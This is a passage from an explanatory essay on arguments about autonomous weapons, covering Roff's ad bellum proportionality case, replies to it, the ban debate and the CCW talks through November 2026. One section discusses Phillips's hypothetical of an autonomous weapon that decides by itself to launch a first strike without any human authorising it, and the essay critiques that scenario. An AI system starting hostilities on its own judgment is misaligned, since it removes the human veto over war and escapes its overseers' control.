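Even this modest effect may be overstated. People who read that a government has chosen drones may assume the mission is especially dangerous for troops and support drones for that reason. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, ran three new experiments in which the weather decided whether the attack used drones or ground troops. Support was then the same for both. This is evidence against Asaro's worry about the public, but it does not show how leaders behave. They can act without public support, and may think more about casualties than the average survey respondent.

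Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, studied what happens after a crisis has begun. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team half an hour to plan a response to a scenario in which a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four teams learned that it was an unarmed drone, and none of them recommended a military strike. The other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died, and all three recommended strikes. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one of the drone teams concluded. Seven teams is a very small sample, but a survey of 158 US officers gave similar results, even when the pilot of the crewed plane survived.

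Two real cases fit this pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues in his later book, *The Remote Revolution*, that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to grow into a wider war. If AWS have the same effect, they would bring more small clashes and perhaps fewer large wars. Total harm could then rise or fall, but Roff considers only how it could rise.

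But his wargames concern the side that loses a machine, while Roff's argument about hostility concerns the side whose people the machines kill. Even if State D is calmer because it has no dead to avenge, State A could still be angrier for the reason Roff gives. The wargames do suggest that State D would find it easier to stop after a failed first round, a point Roff leaves out.

Phillips thinks fears of more war are exaggerated for a different reason. If states follow the principle of last resort, cheap weapons will not lead them into wars they could have avoided. He adds that the states able to build AWS are mostly large, stable democracies, whose immense bureaucracies will guard against rash use. He concludes that if the spread of AWS is not so bad, State D has no reason to count it as a harm.

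The appeal to last resort is circular because it assumes that governments will follow the principle. Last resort is a rule about when governments ought to fight, and Sharkey and Asaro predict that some governments will be more tempted to ignore it.

Democratic oversight is a better reply, but the history of drones does not support it well. The CIA began its strikes in Pakistan in 2004, and Saeed and Spagat note that the US government did not officially acknowledge its drone programme until 2012. They quote a leaked US cable from 2008 in which Pakistan's elected prime minister, Yusuf Raza Gilani, privately accepted the strikes, saying, "We'll protest in the National Assembly and then ignore it." Both countries had legislatures that could have objected, but secrecy made that harder. Phillips's assumption about who will build AWS is also doubtful, given what Rogozin had said about Russia seven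 years earlier.

### Can anyone calculate this?

Blanchard and Taddeo reject these arguments for reasons that do not depend on the experiments. They first object that nobody can calculate how a weapon will affect a series of future wars, because each war changes the length and severity of the next in ways that follow no general rule. They borrow this point from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who was answering the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke. Moltke had argued that fighting without restraint is kinder because it ends wars sooner. Walzer replied that this works only if the other side cannot respond in kind. If both sides fight with less restraint, the war may be shorter or longer.

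This objection weakens Roff's arms race argument, which requires State D to estimate the harm of wars between other countries that may never happen. It weakens her hostility argument less, because State D has to predict only how its own war will go, as any government must. But if distant wars are too uncertain to count, State D cannot count much benefit from deterring future aggressors either. Uncertainty also does not make a war permissible, since a government still has to act on its best guess.

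Blanchard and Taddeo also complain that both sides of the debate confuse proportionality with precision. A weapon can have a small blast radius and still be used in a war that does far more harm than good. They are right, but Roff does not make this mistake. She allows that AWS might put nearly all the harm on the aggressor, and her argument would be the same if the weapons never missed. Blanchard and Taddeo also say that when leaders break the rule of last resort because war has become easier to wage, the fault lies with the leaders and not with the weapon. This does not affect Roff's argument much either, because she mentions last resort only in passing and counts any harm that State D can foresee, whoever is at fault.

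Finally, Blanchard and Taddeo argue that AWS would change what war is, as nuclear weapons did, so nobody can compare the number of wars before and after. They respond to critics who warn of a rush to war by asking "rush to what?" This does not refute Roff's principle, because people would still die in these new wars and their deaths would still count. But if AWS would change war that much, her evidence is weaker, because a count of how wars ended between 1816 and 1991 is a poor guide to how a war between machines and soldiers would end, and drone strikes in Pakistan are not much better. The same doubt applies to anyone who uses Lin-Greenberg's wargames to argue that AWS would keep conflicts small.

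## The essay in the debate over banning autonomous weapons

When Roff spoke at Case Western Reserve in September 2014, campaigners had been calling for a ban on autonomous weapons for almost two years. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, published the report *Losing Humanity* in November 2012. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the loop*, call it "a scathing critique" and credit it with starting a lively debate about whether such weapons are lawful. In April 2013 Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. That spring Christof Heyns, who reported to the UN on unlawful killings, urged states to stop testing, producing and deploying these weapons until they had agreed on rules for them.

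### The case for a ban and the replies

Campaigners argued that a machine could not reliably tell a civilian from a fighter or weigh civilian deaths against a military advantage. They also feared that nobody would answer for an unlawful killing, because a court cannot punish a machine, and its programmer and commander may not have foreseen what it would do. Many also thought that letting a machine decide that someone should die offended human dignity. The ICRC raised a similar concern in May 2014 at the first meeting on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty whose parties discuss these weapons in Geneva. The ICRC spoke of "a deep sense of discomfort" with weapons that put the use of force beyond human control.

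Schmitt and Thurnher replied by distinguishing whether a weapon is lawful from whether a particular use of it is. An AWS that cannot recognise civilians may still be lawful in a desert or on the open sea, where there are none. A commander who sends it into a crowded city breaks the law and can be prosecuted. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued that autonomy would arrive in small steps, which would make it hard to say what a ban covered. They also argued that a ban might rule out machines that would have killed fewer civilians.

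Newton's *Back to the Future* (2015), published in the same journal issue as Roff's essay, makes a similar case. Newton admits that the fine-grained judgments the law demands seem "almost unimaginable" in a computer. But he expects machines to act without passion or prejudice and to share information instantly, so they might eventually obey the law more consistently than soldiers. He thinks they could help armies tell civilians from fighters, deter violations in civil wars, and defeat enemies who hide among city populations.

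Newton also doubts that a ban would work, since someone will always gain by ignoring it. He points to the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, after which, he says, landmine use declined only minimally and improvised bombs spread. But the source he cites reported that deaths from landmines had fallen to their lowest level since tracking began in 1999, which is consistent with a partly obeyed ban saving lives. He adds that the law has usually adapted to new weapons after they appeared instead of forbidding them in advance. One exception is the 1995 ban by the parties to the CCW on lasers designed to blind people permanently, which came before armies were using them regularly.

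### What Roff adds

Roff's argument would still apply if everything Newton hopes for came true, so that State D's machines never hit a civilian and a named officer answered for every attack. State A's people would still know that State D had sent only machines to kill their soldiers, and other governments would still see that the machines had worked. The harms Roff predicts come from how people react to AWS, so better software cannot remove them. Most of the replies to the campaigners therefore do not answer her argument.

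Her argument also differs from the objection about dignity, although the two sound alike. She writes that a state using AWS tells its enemy that the enemy's lives "are not worth sending a human combatant to fight". People who object on grounds of dignity think the killing is wrong for a reason of this kind, even if nobody learns how it happened. Roff's argument depends on the enemy believing this message and fighting on because of it. Her argument does not require agreement on what dignity is, but it would be false if enemies did not react as she expects.

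Roff's case would still weaken as the machines improved. If they killed fewer civilians, each round of fighting would do less harm and the enemy would probably have less to resent. More capable machines would also be more likely to win in the first round, before any soldiers had to fight.

### Restraint, a rule against first use, or a ban

Roff concludes that states must "forbear from autonomous killing" and that anyone who finds autonomous weapons disproportionate in theory should be very wary of using them in practice, but she does not call for a treaty. Her argument could support at least three policies, some better than others.

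Her conclusion applies most directly to a single government, which should not plan to fight with AWS, whatever other governments do. This is least convincing when the enemy already has them. Roff doesn't say what weapons State A uses. If it invades with machines, State D's AWS would mostly destroy machines, killing few people and causing less of the resentment she describes. State D could also hardly be blamed for an arms race that State A had started. Without AWS of its own, State D would have to send soldiers against machines, and would prevent little harm by doing so.

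A rule against using AWS first would avoid this problem. It would restrain the state whose example matters most and leave its victim free to respond in kind. The 1925 Geneva Protocol on chemical and biological weapons worked roughly like this, because many states joined it but reserved the right to retaliate. But a rule against first use would allow every state to build AWS, and it would be hard to enforce. The same drone may be able to attack with or without an operator, and its wreckage may not show which happened, so each side could accuse the other of having used AWS first.

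The arms race is the best reason for a ban, because it is a collective problem. Suppose ten states are ready to adopt AWS, and if any two of them do, the resulting race will cause 200 units of harm, on the same invented scale as before. If the other nine are going to adopt AWS anyway, the tenth adds none of the 200 units by joining them, and the same is true of each of the ten. Under Roff's test, applied to one state at a time, none of this harm would count against any of them, although an agreement that held back nine of them would prevent all of it.

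A ban would also have to cover armies that mix soldiers and machines, while Roff's case is a defence by machines alone. Her arms race argument still applies to mixed armies, but her arguments about imminence and hostility are weaker because the soldiers can claim self-defence and the enemy faces people.

Roff's reasoning about hostility also suggests a narrower ban. People resent machines that kill people, and probably care much less about machines that shoot down missiles. In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people, prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and restrict the rest. Roff's argument fits the first recommendation quite well.

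### Why the argument fits badly in Geneva

The CCW's full title refers to weapons that "May Be Deemed to Be Excessively Injurious or to Have Indiscriminate Effects". Both descriptions concern what a weapon does to the people it hits. Neither covers the objections that AWS make peace harder to negotiate or make governments more willing to fight.

Lawyers also have a reason to keep the two sets of rules apart. The rules of conduct bind both sides equally, so the ICRC can ask an aggressor to spare civilians without first getting it to admit to aggression. The UN Charter governs whether a state may fight at all, and that decision falls mostly to the Security Council. If the right to use a weapon depended on having a just cause, both sides would claim the right. Roff notes that both sides in a war often believe their cause is just.

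A ban would avoid this difficulty because it would apply to everyone. States could adopt it to prevent wars and still write it as an ordinary rule about weapons. Roff's argument is compatible with a CCW treaty, but it is not the kind of reason that the CCW's parties meet to discuss.

The threshold argument has appeared in the wider debate from the start. Human Rights Watch included it in *Losing Humanity*. Heyns warned in his 2013 report that AWS might lower the threshold for going to war. He reasoned that a public that loses no soldiers may stop paying attention, and armed conflict may then come to seem normal rather than a last resort.

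In July 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter that came closer to Roff's position. They wrote that replacing soldiers with machines would reduce casualties for the side that owned the machines but lower the threshold for going to battle, and they named an arms race as the main danger. They asked for a ban on offensive AWS "beyond meaningful human control". Roff feared much the same harms, but the signatories asked all governments to act together.

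The argument was also relevant to the UN General Assembly, which deals with international security in general. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on AWS, including on legal, ethical and security questions. His 2024 report includes concerns about an arms race and a lower threshold for using force, as well as the familiar concerns about civilians.

### A weapon that starts a war by itself

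Phillips rejects Roff's argument from proportionality but has his own ad bellum objection. In Roff's example, the government of State D decides to go to war, and the machines only fight it. Phillips is more worried about machines that a state has already deployed in peacetime and that decide for themselves whom to fight and when. He thinks such weapons violate the principle of proper authority.

Phillips makes the example as favourable to autonomous weapons as he can. A state has an AWS that monitors armed groups abroad. One day it correctly concludes that an attack is imminent and that diplomacy cannot stop it. It strikes before anyone in the government has time to respond, and it removes the threat with minimal civilian deaths and no losses to the state. Phillips asks, "Who went to war here?" Only a legitimate authority may start a war, and no person or government decided to start this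 one.

One could reply that the state authorised the machine in advance, but Phillips answers that defenders of autonomous weapons cannot consistently say this. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, for example, wants the weapons to enforce the law impartially, and a machine that acts purely in the name of justice is not carrying out the will of a particular state. Phillips's answer works against MacIntosh, but not against a government that just wants its autonomous weapons to defend it.

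Phillips has a better answer, which he takes from the philosopher Yitzhak Benbaji. The people in whose name a state fights should be able to veto the war, and so should the people the war is supposed to help. If the Kuwaitis had objected to the American-led war to free them in 1991, that would have been a good sign that the war was unjust. Nobody can veto a war that a machine has already begun. A parliament could vote on the weapon beforehand, but it would be agreeing to wars whose enemies and causes it did not yet know.

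This is a strong objection to machines that nobody can stop. It is weaker if the government builds in a delay or requires an official to confirm the first strike, since either would restore the veto. It also has little force against a system that only shoots down incoming missiles under narrow orders, because by the time it fires, someone else has already started hostilities.

Phillips's objection has two advantages over Roff's. It does not depend on predicting how enemies or other governments will behave, and states could meet it without giving up AWS, by agreeing that only people may decide to start hostilities. A loose precedent is the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Phillips doesn't ask for a ban, and he leaves open whether philosophers should revise the principle of proper authority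 instead.

### Regulation and human control

Ten years after Roff's essay, the same journal published Martin's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality* (2025), which concerns proportionality in the conduct of war (in bello) rather than in going to war. Martin starts from the view that states are unlikely to prohibit AWS and that the weapons may sometimes fail to comply with humanitarian law. He argues that weighing civilian harm against military advantage takes complex, context-dependent judgment, which will be difficult for a machine run by AI. He therefore wants to adjust the law so that it governs these weapons better.

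Martin's approach is more practical than Roff's if he is right that a ban is unlikely. But it addresses different harms. A state could follow improved rules in every attack and still prolong the war or start an arms race in the ways she describes.

Roff later researched meaningful human control, the idea that people must understand a weapon well enough, and have enough power over it, to be responsible for how it uses force. With Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that had promoted the idea, she wrote a briefing paper for the CCW's expert meeting in April 2016, where she also spoke as an expert. They wrote that such control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for its users, the ability to intervene in time, and someone who is accountable.

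Human control would help with the campaigners' concerns about civilians and responsibility, but it would do much less to reduce the hostility Roff predicted in 2015. Even if an operator thousands of miles away has complete control of a drone, the people under it will still see a machine sent by a country that risks no pilot. Most of her evidence came from such remotely operated drones. Requiring an operator would not put anyone back in the region either, since the operator could work from their own country.

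Roff later worked at the AI company DeepMind and at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a research centre that does much of its work for the US military. She also advised the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside experts that counsels the Pentagon, on the ethics of AI. In 2019 the board recommended that military AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and the Defense Department adopted a version of these five principles the next year. These principles govern how the military builds and uses AI, not when the country may go to war. Her work for the board is consistent with her 2015 argument, since someone can think it wrong to fight a war with AWS and still want the Pentagon to use AI more carefully.

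### The talks up to November 2026

The CCW talks continued without producing a treaty. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. At the review conference in 2021, most countries wanted to open negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Military Powers Stymie Ban* (2021) blames Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing those negotiations.

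Support for binding rules has grown since. In August 2026 the UN and the ICRC jointly called for bans on some AWS and restrictions on others. PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) notes that they did not seek a blanket ban. Stop Killer Robots also favours combining prohibitions with regulations. On 5 September a group of government experts finished three years of work on the subject. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), a record number of states now supported negotiating binding rules, although others had heavily diluted the group's final report.

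At the next review conference, in Geneva in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, among the convention's 128 parties and beyond. Russia and the United States, which want more freedom to develop these weapons, resisted.

In the early hours of 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they did not commit to binding rules, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people might see the glass as half full or half empty. According to Ziegler's *Geneva talks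 on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed a mandate to begin drafting an instrument on the use of autonomous weapons systems, while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator.

The campaigners' disappointment seems justified, because the new mandate leaves the main dispute unresolved and any party can still block binding rules in 2028. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as supporters of the landmine ban did in 1997. This would avoid the consensus rule, but Russia and the United States would probably stay out. Although the treaty might still discourage other countries from acquiring AWS, it would do little to stop an arms race between the states best able to build them.
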